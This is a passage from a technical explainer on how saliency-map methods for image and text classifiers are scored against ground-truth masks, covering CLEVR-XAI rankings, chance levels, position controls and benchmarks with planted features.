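| Integrated gradients | 0.71 (0.27) | 0.53 (0.18) |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 (0.33) | 0.49 (0.19) |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 (0.20) | 0.53 (0.14) |
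| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 (0.24) | 0.52 (0.17) |
| VarGrad | 0.58 (0.34) | 0.46 (0.24) |
| Gradient | 0.49 (0.35) | 0.34 (0.18) |
| Gradient×Input | 0.43 (0.34) | 0.31 (0.17) |
| Deconvnet | 0.18 (0.16) | 0.21 (0.15) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 (0.10) | 0.17 (0.23) |

The two scores put the methods in nearly the same order. They differ most clearly on integrated gradients, which beats Guided Backpropagation by 0.13 on mass accuracy but ties with it on rank accuracy. Rank-based and mass-based scores don't always agree this closely. In the experiment by Bykov and colleagues, mass accuracy and ROC AUC ranked the maps in opposite orders.

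### Why Grad-CAM did badly

One likely cause of Grad-CAM's low scores is its coarse resolution. Each cell of the 7 × 7 grid corresponds to about 330 image pixels, while a small target object covers only 189 on average, so even a map that highlights the right cell puts much of its saliency outside the object. For large targets, Grad-CAM's rank accuracy was 0.55.

The other cause is that Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the whole grid. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, analyse this problem for satellite and aerial images, which often contain several objects of interest. Suppose a channel responds equally to two objects, each covering *N* of the grid's *Z* cells, and the gradient is *g*₁ on the first object, *g*₂ on the second and zero elsewhere. The channel's weight is:

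weight = (*N*/*Z*) × (*g*₁ + *g*₂)

Grad-CAM multiplies the whole channel by this one number. If a question concerns only the first object, *g*₁ may be 1 and *g*₂ may be 0, but the channel still gives both objects the same saliency. A channel that responds to metal would highlight every metal object, whichever one the question was about. This matters less in a photograph with a single object.

### Saliency outside the target

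Subtracting a method's mass accuracy for the target from its mass accuracy for all objects gives the share of saliency on the other objects. The share on the background is one minus the mass accuracy for all objects.

| Method | Target | Other objects | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
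| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.68 |

Integrated gradients scores lower than LRP almost entirely because of the saliency it places on other objects. Some of that saliency may be correct, since the network has to tell the target apart from the other objects and compares parts of the image in pairs. Saliency on the background is harder to justify, although the masks leave out shadows, which the network could use to recognize shapes.

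Some of the shortfall may also come from the network's uncertainty. When the network gave its answer a probability above 0.99999, LRP's mass accuracy rose to 0.90 and its standard deviation fell from 0.17 to 0.09. Arras and colleagues suggest that an uncertain network relies on several objects, in which case a lower score would accurately reflect the network's behavior.

### Why mass accuracy varies more

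For every method except Grad-CAM, mass accuracy varied more from question to question than rank accuracy did. Arras and colleagues attribute this to a few extreme pixel values, which, like the spike in the ten-feature example, affect mass accuracy far more than rank accuracy. If one background pixel becomes the most salient in the image, it pushes at most one target pixel out of the top *K*. With a target of 428 pixels, this lowers rank accuracy by at most 1/428, or about 0.002.

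The variation is largest for the gradient-based methods. On three questions that the network answered correctly with very high confidence, the plain gradient had mass accuracies of 0.25, 0.10 and 0.85, while LRP had 0.98, 0.97 and 0.94. Many gradient maps have almost none of their saliency on the target and many have nearly all of it there, so the gradient's average of 0.49 doesn't describe a typical map.

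Grad-CAM is the exception because its mass accuracy is almost always low. Its rank accuracy has a median of 0.01 but an average of 0.17, so the method misses the target almost completely on many questions and does fairly well on others.

### A check using colour questions

Scoring against the masks assumes that the network bases its answer on the target object. To answer a question about shape, it might use the object's shadow or its outline against the background, but an object's colour is visible only on the object. Arras and colleagues therefore repeated the test with colour questions alone and chose the methods' settings again for this subset.

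The scores barely changed for the best methods. LRP's mass accuracy rose from 0.85 to 0.87, and integrated gradients' fell from 0.71 to 0.70. Guided Backpropagation's rose from 0.58 to 0.64, while SmoothGrad's fell from 0.60 to 0.55. Arras and colleagues conclude that the network mainly uses the target object regardless of the question.

The result makes it unlikely that shadows and outlines distort the scores much. But this evidence relies on the same saliency methods that the benchmark is meant to test, and even a colour question requires the network to find the right object first. Changing the other objects and checking whether the answer changes would test the assumption more directly.

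The network's accuracy provides some independent support. If it used the wrong object, it would still be right about half the time on size and material, which have two possible values each, and less often on shape and colour. It got only 1.8 per cent of the simple questions wrong, so lucky answers based on the wrong object can't make up much more than another 1.8 per cent. That is too few to explain why even LRP's mass accuracy is 0.15 below perfect.

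### Results for complex questions

For the complex questions, Arras and colleagues left out counting, at which the network was less accurate. They also excluded questions to which the correct answer was that no such object exists. Each cell in the table gives mass accuracy first and rank accuracy second:

| Method | Unique | Unique first-non-empty | Union | All objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.82 / 0.64 | 0.84 / 0.64 | 0.91 / 0.70 | 0.96 / 0.78 |
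| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.49 | 0.70 / 0.51 | 0.87 / 0.65 | 0.97 / 0.74 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.65 / 0.50 | 0.65 / 0.50 | 0.71 / 0.51 | 0.75 / 0.54 |
| Gradient | 0.45 / 0.28 | 0.46 / 0.29 | 0.56 / 0.34 | 0.62 / 0.38 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.15 / 0.22 | 0.16 / 0.23 | 0.27 / 0.34 | 0.34 / 0.42 |

Each mask contains the one before it, so a map's mass accuracy can't fall from left to right. The differences between methods are more informative. LRP leads integrated gradients by 0.15 on mass accuracy with the unique mask, but by only 0.04 with the union mask. LRP is therefore clearly better at finding the objects the network uses if those are only the ones the question singles out, but the two methods are almost equally good if the network uses every object that the program considers. The benchmark can't settle which is the case, because nobody knows which mask best matches the objects the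 network uses.

### How pooling affects the scores

For each method and score, Arras and colleagues reported the best result from ten ways of pooling the colour channels. For rank accuracy, taking the largest absolute value across the three channels worked best for every method that needed pooling. For mass accuracy, summing the squares worked best, in some cases after setting negative values to zero.

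These choices can reverse the order of two pixels. Suppose one pixel has the values 0.5, 0 and 0, and another has 0.3, 0.3 and −0.3. The first has the larger maximum (0.5 against 0.3), but the second has the larger sum of squares (0.27 against 0.25). The mass and rank columns were therefore computed from the same methods and images, but not from exactly the same maps.

Squaring gave the highest mass accuracy, as expected from the ten-feature example, where it also raised the score. But the benchmark didn't square every method's values the same number of times. The best version of the plain gradient method squared the gradient before pooling, and pooling squared the result again, so a pixel with twice the gradient of another counted 16 times as much. For LRP and integrated gradients, only pooling squared the values, so a pixel with twice the saliency counted four times as much. Grad-CAM's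 map needed no pooling, so it wasn't squared.

The fourth power probably explains part of the large variation in the gradient's mass accuracy. If a few pixels with steep gradients hold most of the saliency, the score depends mainly on whether those pixels lie on the target.

### The baseline image

Integrated gradients originally used a black image as the baseline. With that baseline, its mass accuracy and rank accuracy were both 0.27. With a grey baseline made from the average colour of the training images, they rose to 0.71 and 0.53, respectively.

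The formula shows why the baseline matters so much:

saliency = (pixel value − baseline value) × (average gradient between baseline and image)

A grey background pixel might have a value of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a black baseline, the first factor is 0.5, so the pixel can receive a lot of saliency. If the baseline is 0.5 instead, the first factor is 0 and the pixel receives none, whatever the network does.

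The low background saliency of integrated gradients is therefore partly a result of choosing a grey baseline. Grey is a sensible baseline for scenes on a grey surface, but most photographs have no single background colour. A grey baseline could also give a grey cube low saliency, even when the question is about that cube. Gradient×Input has a related problem, because it depends on how the pixel values are scaled. Arras and colleagues expect it would have scored better if they had shifted the values to bring the background close to zero.

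### Other settings

SmoothGrad did best with 300 noisy copies and a noise level of 0.05. Its inventors recommend 50 copies and a noise level between 0.10 and 0.20. With no more than 100 copies and a noise level of at least 0.10, its mass accuracy would have been at least 0.10 lower and its rank accuracy at least 0.08 lower, leaving it little better than the plain gradient. Arras and colleagues tried no more than 300 copies, so using more might have improved the scores further.

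Guided Backpropagation scored about 0.10 higher when its rule was applied throughout the network instead of only in the convolutional layers, but Deconvnet's score fell to near zero when its own rule was applied everywhere.

LRP's results depended on the rule for dividing a neuron's saliency among its inputs. Suppose a neuron has one unit of saliency to pass back, and its three inputs contributed 3, 1 and −2 to its value. A rule that divides the saliency in proportion to all the contributions gives the inputs 1.5, 0.5 and −1. A second rule counts only positive contributions and gives the inputs 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The best version of LRP used the second rule in every layer except the first, where it used a special rule for pixel values. Using the first rule in every layer "performed very poorly", although earlier studies had found it worked well for text.

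### What tuning on the benchmark means for the ranking

Arras and colleagues chose all these settings by trying different options on the simple questions and keeping those that scored best against the masks. They acknowledge that someone using a saliency method in practice has no such masks to guide the choice.

The results show what each method can achieve when its settings are chosen by someone who already knows where the saliency should go. The winning settings weren't just lucky, since random error in the averages is well below 0.01 with roughly 39,000 correctly answered questions across 10,000 scenes. But if Arras and colleagues had used the black baseline of integrated gradients' inventors, with no other change, the method would have dropped from third place to ninth out of 11 on both scores.

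The methods also had unequal chances to improve. SmoothGrad came in four versions, with five noise levels and four numbers of copies. With ten ways of pooling, this makes 800 possible maps per question. The plain gradient had 20 and Grad-CAM had three, all from the last convolutional block.

On this network, LRP can locate the target very well, while Grad-CAM and Deconvnet did badly even with the best settings tried. Small differences in the middle of the table are a weak basis for choosing a method, since changing the settings can move a method's score by 0.10 or more. Scores for the default settings would also have been useful.

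The complex questions are a partial check, because Arras and colleagues reused the settings from the simple questions unchanged, and the order of the methods stayed largely the same. But the scenes and the network were also the same, so the results don't show whether the settings would work elsewhere. Samek, a coauthor of the study, helped develop LRP, which makes replication by other groups more valuable.

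### Whether later work confirms the ranking

No later study appears to have tested all ten methods on CLEVR-XAI with newer networks. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues, including Samek, repeated part of the comparison in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022), but they tested only LRP and Excitation Backprop, again on a Relation Network.

The researchers wanted to know whether the way a network is written affects its saliency maps. Many networks contain batch normalization layers, which rescale the values passing through them. After training, the rescaling is fixed, so a programmer can merge it into a neighbouring layer without changing the network's outputs. LRP can still produce a different map for the merged network, because it passes saliency back one layer at a time.

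With merged layers, LRP still led in mass accuracy, scoring 0.83 to Excitation Backprop's 0.70 on simple questions and 0.86 to 0.77 on complex ones. LRP did less well in rank accuracy on complex questions, scoring 0.54 without merging and 0.63 with it, while Excitation Backprop scored 0.66 and 0.62. Merging does not change the network's answers, so LRP's gain of 0.09 comes entirely from how the network is written. Arras and colleagues had found no benefit from merging, and both methods had scored 0.70 with the same union mask. Pooling may explain some of the difference, because Pahde and colleagues used squared values for rank accuracy as well.

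The two scores sometimes disagreed in another test, which used photographs with boxes around the objects. On the VGG-16 network with merged layers, a version of LRP that includes negative contributions scored higher than Excitation Backprop on mass accuracy (0.77 versus 0.70) but lower on rank accuracy (0.67 versus 0.71).

The ranking is harder to apply to newer networks. Many image models are now transformers, which process an image as a set of patches and use several "attention heads" to relate the patches. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) found that papers often don't specify which layer they used, or whether they averaged the heads before or after weighting them by the gradient. Two papers that report using Grad-CAM may therefore have used different methods, and neither method necessarily has the weaknesses of the version in CLEVR-XAI.

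*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compared 13 saliency methods on eight networks, including several kinds of transformer, and concluded that the results challenge prevailing views about which methods work well. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, give another reason to doubt that one ranking holds in every case. They used small datasets in which logical rules such as AND and OR determine the label, so they could work out which inputs were sufficient for each answer. Every method they analysed missed necessary information in some situations. They ranked the methods separately for each kind of logical relation.

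## Region size, position and chance levels

A saliency map that contains no information about the model can get a respectable score if the important region is large or always in the same place. To interpret a score, the evaluator needs to know what score such a map would get on the same masks.

### The score of a uniform map

A uniform map gives every feature the same saliency *c*. Write |*I*| and |*U*| for the numbers of important and unimportant features, and *N* for their total. The saliency in the important region is then *c*|*I*|, and the saliency in the unimportant region is *c*|*U*|. The *c* cancels out of every score:

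| Score | Uniform map | Ten-feature example |
|---|---|---|
| Mass accuracy | \|*I*\|/*N* | 0.3 |
| Mass ratio | \|*I*\|/\|*U*\| | 0.43 |
| Mean-saliency ratio | 1 | 1 |
| ROC AUC | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The ROC AUC is 0.5 because every pair is a tie.

Random maps that favour no feature have the same mass accuracy on average. Each feature's expected share of the total saliency is 1/*N*, so the important region's expected share is |*I*|/*N*. Rank accuracy has the same chance level, since a random selection of features contains, on average, important ones in proportion to their number. A single random map can be far from this average. If it puts all its saliency on one random feature out of ten, three of which are important, its mass accuracy is 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise.

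A mass accuracy of 0.6 is strong if the important region covers 5 per cent of the image, because a uniform map would score 0.05. The average important pixel then has 28.5 times as much saliency as the average unimportant one. If the region covers 60 per cent of the image, 0.6 is the chance level, and important and unimportant pixels have the same average saliency.

### Correcting for region size

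An evaluator can correct mass accuracy for region size in several ways, which don't always agree. Suppose map A has a mass accuracy of 0.6 for a region covering 5 per cent of its image, and map B has 0.9 for a region covering 60 per cent.

| Correction | Map A | Map B | Best possible for A | Best possible for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the chance level | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Divide by the chance level | 12 | 1.5 | 20 | 1.67 |
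| Subtract, then divide by the largest possible gain | 0.58 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean-saliency ratio | 28.5 | 6 | no limit | no limit |

Subtraction is simple, but even a perfect map can't score above 0.40 for the larger region. Division exaggerates this difference, so a few images with tiny regions can dominate an average.

The third correction gives every perfect map a score of 1 and is the only one that puts B ahead. Its drawback is that scores below the chance level depend heavily on region size. A map that misses the region completely scores −0.05 if the region covers 5 per cent of the image and −1.5 if it covers 60 per cent, so one complete miss on the larger region offsets the scores of one and a half perfect maps.

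Baer's package can adjust its ROC AUC and precision-recall scores for region size, but the paper mentions no such adjustment for mass accuracy or rank accuracy. The sample program prints an adjusted precision-recall score, which presumably has a chance level of 0, next to an unadjusted mass accuracy with a chance level of 0.3.

The package also includes a score from eye-tracking research, where it is called normalized scanpath saliency (NSS). It rescales the map to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages the rescaled values over the important features. In the ten-feature example, the mean is 0.27 and the standard deviation is 0.29, so the score is (0.567 − 0.27)/0.29, or 1.02. Random maps score 0 on average whatever the size of the region, but the maximum score depends on size. For a region that is a share *p* of the input, the maximum is √((1 − *p*)/*p*), which is 4.36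 for a 5 per cent region and 0.82 for a 60 per cent region.

### Large targets in CLEVR-XAI

Arras and colleagues repeated their test on the simple questions whose target object covered more than 1,000 pixels, to exclude small objects and large ones that were partly hidden. The table also includes their run with only very confident answers.

| Method | Mass accuracy, all | Mass accuracy, confident answers | Mass accuracy, large targets | Rank accuracy, all | Rank accuracy, large targets |
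|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.55 |

They interpret the higher scores for large targets as a sign that these questions are easier, but a larger target also raises the chance level. The average target covers 2.6 per cent of the image, while the chance level in the large-target group ranges from 6.1 per cent for a 1,000-pixel target to 12.5 per cent for the largest target, which has 2,040 pixels.

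To estimate how much this matters, suppose that a method puts a fixed share *q* of its saliency on the target and spreads the rest evenly over the image. If the target covers a share *p* of the image, then:

mass accuracy = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *p*

For Gradient×Input, a mass accuracy of 0.43 with *p* = 0.026 gives *q* = 0.415. Even if every large target had the maximum size, the score would rise only to 0.49, well below the actual 0.77. For LRP, the same calculation gives a rise from 0.85 to 0.87, while the actual score is 0.91.

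The estimate is less reliable for LRP, because most of its stray saliency falls on other objects. The objects in a scene together cover 2,654 pixels on average, so a target of more than 1,000 pixels usually takes up a large part of that area. If LRP spread its stray saliency evenly over the objects, target size alone could account for most or all of its gain of 0.06.

That explanation doesn't work for Gradient×Input. Over all the simple questions, only 0.56 of its saliency fell on the objects, but when the target was large, 0.77 fell on the target alone, so much less must have fallen on the background. The smaller background left by larger objects doesn't fully explain this, because even in the most crowded scene, where objects cover 41 per cent of the image, spreading the stray saliency evenly would put only 0.69 on all the objects.

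Easier questions don't obviously explain the gain either. If they did, and the network's confidence indicates how easy a question is, scores should also have risen for confident answers. LRP's rose by 0.05, but Gradient×Input's rose by only 0.01. Confidence is an imperfect measure of difficulty, so this doesn't rule out easier questions as the explanation. Another possibility is that a larger target is more likely to contain the few pixels with steep gradients that hold most of a gradient map's saliency. Evaluators could test this by rendering the same scene from different distances and asking the same question each time.

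The result for LRP is clearer with rank accuracy, which rose from 0.72 for targets in general to 0.73 for large ones. Subtracting the chance level and dividing by the largest possible gain changes 0.72 to 0.71, and 0.73 to between 0.69 and 0.71. After this correction, LRP ranks the pixels of large targets no better than those of targets in general.

Target size also affects which method scores higher. The plain gradient is 0.22 behind integrated gradients on all questions but 0.02 ahead on large targets. The chance level can't explain this reversal, because it is the same for both methods on the same questions. For someone choosing a method from this benchmark, the most relevant results are therefore those for targets of a similar relative size to their own.

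### Regions that fill the image

As the region grows, the chance level of mass accuracy and rank accuracy approaches 1. Klotz and colleagues show that when the region fills the whole image, every map gets a perfect score, including a random one. This is common in satellite and aerial images. For example, if a picture shows unbroken forest, the mask for "forest" covers every pixel. Correcting for size doesn't help, because the third correction becomes 0/0, and ROC AUC is undefined too.

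They tested two scores on three datasets. One was rank accuracy. The other, top-*K* intersection, is the same except that the evaluator chooses the number of top pixels instead of using the size of the region. They also scored random maps, which provide a chance level without any calculation. The results for rank accuracy were:

| Dataset | Random map | Five saliency methods |
|---|---|---|
| BigEarthNet | 0.42 | 0.43 to 0.48 |
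| DeepGlobe | 0.37 | 0.44 to 0.48 |
| Five Billion Pixels | 0.41 | 0.45 to 0.50 |

On BigEarthNet, LRP had a top-*K* intersection of 0.43, slightly worse than the random map's 0.45. Without the random map for comparison, 0.43 might look like moderate success. Images with a single type of land cover narrow the gaps between average scores, because every map gets a perfect score on them.

Klotz and colleagues checked the reliability of ten evaluation metrics. A reliable metric's score should stay about the same when a small disturbance leaves the model's prediction unchanged, and should change when a larger disturbance changes the prediction. On a reliability scale from 0 to 1, rank accuracy and top-*K* intersection scored lowest, at 0.52 and 0.51. The best metric, which measures how much a map changes when the input changes slightly, scored 0.79.

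The two localization scores were stable under small disturbances but changed too little under large ones. Klotz and colleagues attribute this mainly to masks that fill the image, because the score is then always 1. The result is therefore little evidence of how these scores behave when regions are small. To avoid the problem, evaluators can leave out images with such masks and report how many they left out.

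### Objects near the centre

People tend to photograph things in the middle of the frame, so a map that highlights the centre of every image can beat a uniform map without using the model or the image. Arras and colleagues cite earlier work in which pointing to the centre did well in the pointing game. The random object positions in CLEVR-XAI reduce this problem.

Suppose each image is divided into a 3 × 3 grid and one cell contains the object. The object is in the central cell in 60 per cent of the images and is otherwise equally likely to be in any of the other eight. A fixed map gives the central cell saliency 1 and the others 0. When the object is in the centre, the map's ROC AUC is 1. When the object is elsewhere, its cell has lower saliency than the central cell and ties with the seven other unimportant cells, so the ROC AUC is 3.5/8 = 0.4375. The average ROC AUC is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 ×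 0.4375 = 0.775.

The fixed map's average mass accuracy is 0.6, although the region covers only a ninth of each image. Correcting for region size makes the map look even better, because the correction assumes that an uninformative map would score 0.11. If the objects were equally likely to be anywhere, the fixed map would have an average ROC AUC of 0.5 and an average mass accuracy of 0.11, the same as a uniform map.

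### Shuffled AUC

Shuffled AUC corrects for position by taking its negatives from the important locations in other images. The positives are still the important locations in the current image. A map therefore scores well only if it gives more saliency to the locations that are important in the current image than to those that are important in other images.

In the nine-cell example, 60 per cent of the negatives are in the centre. When the current object is also in the centre, the fixed map gives it the same value as those negatives and a higher value than the rest, so the score is 0.6/2 + 0.4 = 0.7. When the object is elsewhere, the map gives it a lower value than the central negatives and the same value as the others, so the score is 0.4/2 = 0.2. The average is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5, the chance level.

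With this correction, even a perfect map that highlights only the object's own cell scores 0.81, because many of the negatives come from that same cell and count as ties. Excluding those negatives would raise the perfect map's score to 1, but it would also raise the fixed central map's score to 0.67.

Bylinskii and colleagues describe other versions of AUC for gaze prediction that also differ in which pixels count as negatives. One uses every pixel without a gaze point, and another uses a uniform random sample of pixels. Both still give an advantage to maps that highlight the centre.

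Shuffled AUC can also penalize a correct explanation. If a classifier relies on a watermark that is always in the bottom left corner, an accurate map highlights that corner in every image. If the watermark is annotated as important, the negatives come from the same corner, so the map scores no better than chance.

### Atari agents and human gaze

*Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues, 2019) used shuffled AUC to compare saliency maps from neural networks with human gaze. The networks learned by trial and error to get high scores in Atari games. Each had an attention layer that assigned a weight to every part of the screen, and the researchers used these weights as the saliency map. The gaze points came from a dataset of eye movements recorded during 44 hours of play, and the negatives were gaze points from other frames.

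They tested two designs adapted from earlier work, DAQN and RS-PPO, and three versions of their own, called FLS. Two of those add up the network's features over all screen positions ("summed" in the table). They trained five agents for each design and game, and the average shuffled AUCs were:

| Design | Breakout | Enduro | Ms. Pac-Man | Seaquest | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAQN | 0.758 | 0.527 | 0.604 | 0.502 | 0.679 |
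| RS-PPO | 0.654 | 0.552 | 0.629 | 0.629 | 0.678 |
| Sparse FLS | 0.530 | 0.530 | 0.520 | 0.453 | 0.656 |
| Sparse FLS, summed | 0.612 | 0.536 | 0.524 | 0.486 | 0.660 |
| Dense FLS, summed | 0.698 | 0.579 | 0.610 | 0.693 | 0.419 |

Three designs came first in at least one game, and Nikulin and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner. They also write that all the models did better than random, but three of the averages are below 0.5. The average of 0.419 could be due to chance, because the five agents varied widely. The two low averages in Seaquest are harder to explain by chance, because they are three to four standard errors below 0.5 if the reported spreads are standard deviations across the agents.

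The researchers also calculated NSS, which has a chance level of 0 for a random map but doesn't correct for position. In Seaquest, Sparse FLS had an NSS of 0.556, well above chance, but a shuffled AUC below chance. In Enduro, a racing game, it had by far the highest NSS (1.588) but a shuffled AUC of only 0.530. Its maps probably matched where players usually look, but not where they looked in a particular frame. Position may not fully explain the difference, because NSS, unlike AUC, also depends on the size of the saliency values.

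An accurate saliency map may also score low, because an agent can play differently from a person. For example, a Sparse FLS agent playing Seaquest ignored targets in the upper part of the screen, so an accurate map of that agent should not highlight those targets, even if a human player watches them.

### A position control for AI-image detectors

Evaluators can also keep the metric unchanged and score a map based only on position. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) does this for a network that distinguishes genuine product-review photographs from AI-generated ones. It uses 200 photographs in which an AI tool had edited one region, and treats the region the tool was asked to change as important. Three of its maps are controls that don't use the network: random noise, a blob in the centre and the output of an edge detector.

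| Map | Average precision | Mass accuracy | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.170 | 0.168 | 0.075 |
| Central blob | 0.462 | 0.216 | 0.560 |
| Edge detector | 0.380 | 0.252 | 0.650 |
| Occlusion | 0.256 | 0.287 | 0.605 |
| Region ensemble | 0.466 | 0.226 | 0.440 |

Kuturin and colleagues developed the region ensemble, which combines three maps based on groups of similar neighbouring pixels. It had the highest average precision, but the central blob scored only 0.004 lower, and they describe the two as level. If they had compared the ensemble only with random noise, it would have looked very successful.

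The best control depended on the score. The edge detector scored highest in the pointing game among maps that worked on all 200 images. It was also the best control on mass accuracy, but occlusion and three other methods scored higher. Kuturin and colleagues therefore compare each method with whichever control does best.

Size and position were also connected, because a very large region almost has to include the centre. On the 58 images with small edits, the region ensemble had an average precision of 0.336 and the central blob 0.290. On the eight with the largest edits, the ensemble had 0.743 and the blob 0.925. A correction for size alone would have missed part of the blob's advantage on those eight images, which are too few to estimate the difference precisely.

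The detector classified only 75 of the 200 edited photographs as fake. Its output for the other 125 may not have depended much on the edited region, so a low score on those photographs doesn't necessarily mean the map was wrong.

A centred blob is a fairly crude control, because objects may cluster somewhere else, such as the lower half of the frame. Averaging the masks of all the other images gives a map of where important regions usually are in that dataset. If a saliency method scores no higher than this average mask, its score is no evidence that it found anything specific to the image.

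## Tests in which the model's reliance is known by construction

The masks in CLEVR-XAI mark the objects that determine the answer to a question, but the network may reach the answer in another way. To get masks that also match what the model relies on, other researchers plant features in the training data, cut connections inside a network or set its weights by hand. This match is least certain when they control only the data and most certain when they write the whole network.

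### Objects pasted into scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built a benchmark called BAM by cutting objects out of photographs and pasting them into pictures of scenes. It has ten kinds of object, ten kinds of scene and 1,000 images of each combination. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, then tested both on images with either part missing:

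| Test images | Object network | Scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object in scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. A pasted dog therefore matters far more to the object network than to the scene network. Nobody knows its exact importance in either network, so BAM's scores are all comparisons. They use the average saliency in the object's region, after scaling each map's values to between 0 and 1:

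- The model contrast score is this average for the object network minus the same average for the scene network.
- The input dependence rate is the share of images in which the scene network's map gives the region less saliency with the object than without it.
- The input independence rate uses a dog whose pixels an optimization has adjusted until the dog has almost no effect on the network's outputs. The rate is the share of images in which adding this dog changes the region's average saliency by less than 10 per cent.

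Each score compares the same region in two maps, so a large or central region gives no advantage, as it does with mass accuracy.

Grad-CAM had the highest contrast of the saliency maps, while Guided Backpropagation's maps changed little from one network to another. Grad-CAM and plain gradients did best on the other two scores. In over 80 per cent of the images, most of the remaining methods, including integrated gradients, gave the region much more saliency when it contained the dog, even though the dog had no effect.

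The contrast score may favour smooth maps such as Grad-CAM's. Suppose the average saliency on the object falls from 0.5 to 0.1 in a smooth map and from 0.05 to 0.01 in a speckled one. Both averages fall by 80%, but the contrasts are 0.4 and 0.04.

Yang and Kim also trained scene networks on images in which a dog appeared in every picture of some scene classes. When only the bamboo forests had a dog, removing it lowered the accuracy on bamboo forests from 97 to 78 per cent. When all ten classes had one, accuracy fell only from 95 to 93 per cent. The dog mattered more when it appeared only in bamboo forests, but the network still classified most of them correctly without it. For many of those images, a map with most of its saliency on the bamboo may be correct.

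### Altered photographs with random labels

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) object to BAM because a network can always rely on the scene alone. They designed datasets in which a model can't be accurate without using the planted feature.

One experiment took photographs of two similar bird species and replaced each label with the result of a coin toss. It then altered the photographs with a positive label, for instance by adding a watermark, and left the others unchanged. The bird now carries no information about the label, so a model that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of 50 per cent.

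More generally, they keep each original label with probability *r* and flip it otherwise. Without using the alteration, a model has an expected accuracy of at most the larger of *r* and 1 − *r*, so a model that does better must be using it. A model could exceed this limit by luck, but with coin-toss labels and 200 test photographs, the probability of guessing 95 per cent of the labels correctly is below one in 10⁴⁰.

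The mask covers every place where an alteration could appear in either class, because a model can also use the absence of an alteration. Similarly, a model in XAI-TRIS can use the empty space where a T would be.

The score is mass accuracy with absolute values. When labels are assigned at random, Zhou and colleagues expect it to be close to 1 whatever the size of the altered region, because only the alteration predicts the label. They trained 100 networks with five kinds of alteration: a watermark, blurred edges, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colours and a stripe of noise. They scored gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP on the 70 per cent of networks whose test accuracy was above 95 per cent.

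None of the five methods scored consistently close to 1. SHAP had the highest average, 0.69, but the regions covered 40 per cent of the image on average, so the chance level was 0.40. Rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1, SHAP's average is about 0.48.

The methods were often better at showing that a watermark was present than that one was absent. SHAP also gave watermarks more saliency when the text was larger. Zhou and colleagues consider this a drawback, since people most need help with artefacts they can't easily see.

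They ran a similar test on beer reviews. After assigning random labels, they changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The classifiers were over 97 per cent accurate, but across 11 training runs only 10.3 per cent of their attention weight fell on these words, which made up 7.9 per cent of the text. Attention was therefore barely better than a uniform map. The test may slightly understate how well attention does, because each weight applies to a representation that the network has computed partly from the surrounding words, so weight on the word after "the" can pass on information about "the".

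### What high accuracy proves

When labels are assigned by coin toss, high accuracy proves that the model uses the alteration, but the model may use only part of it. The watermark consists of "IMG" and four random digits, and a network could detect it from the letters alone. This matters little when maps are scored by mass accuracy, which doesn't penalize a map for leaving out the digits.

A bigger problem is that the model may also use pixels outside the region. Zhou and colleagues state that these can't contribute to high accuracy. That is true of each pixel by itself, but outside pixels can contribute in combination with those inside. For example, a photograph can have a dark centre because someone darkened it or because the bird is black. Comparing the centre with the edges helps distinguish the two cases, so the edges act as a suppressor variable. An accurate map would then give the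 edges some saliency and score below 1. The watermark results are the most convincing because recognizing a watermark depends less on its surroundings.

The expected score is harder to determine when *r* is above 0.5, because the bird then helps to predict the label. Zhou and colleagues used Shapley values, the rule from game theory behind SHAP. The rule averages what the altered region adds to accuracy when it is the only information and what it adds to the rest of the image. For a perfect classifier, accuracy is 0.5 with no information and 1 with the altered region, whether or not the rest is available. Let *a* be the accuracy with the rest alone:

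value of the altered region = ½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − *a*)]

value of the rest = ½ × [(*a* − 0.5) + (1 − 1)]

The two values add up to ½, so the altered region's share is 1.5 − *a*. Since *a* can't exceed *r*, the share is at least 1.5 − *r*, or 0.7 if *r* is 0.8. Many of the maps fell outside this range.

But if *r* is 1, the species alone determines the label, and a network can classify perfectly without using the watermark. The formula still gives the watermark at least half the credit, because it measures how well the watermark separates the classes in the data, regardless of whether the network uses it. Zhou and colleagues call the step that leads to this result "somewhat counter-intuitive". Their results for coin-toss labels don't depend on that step and are stronger evidence.

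### Rules of increasing complexity

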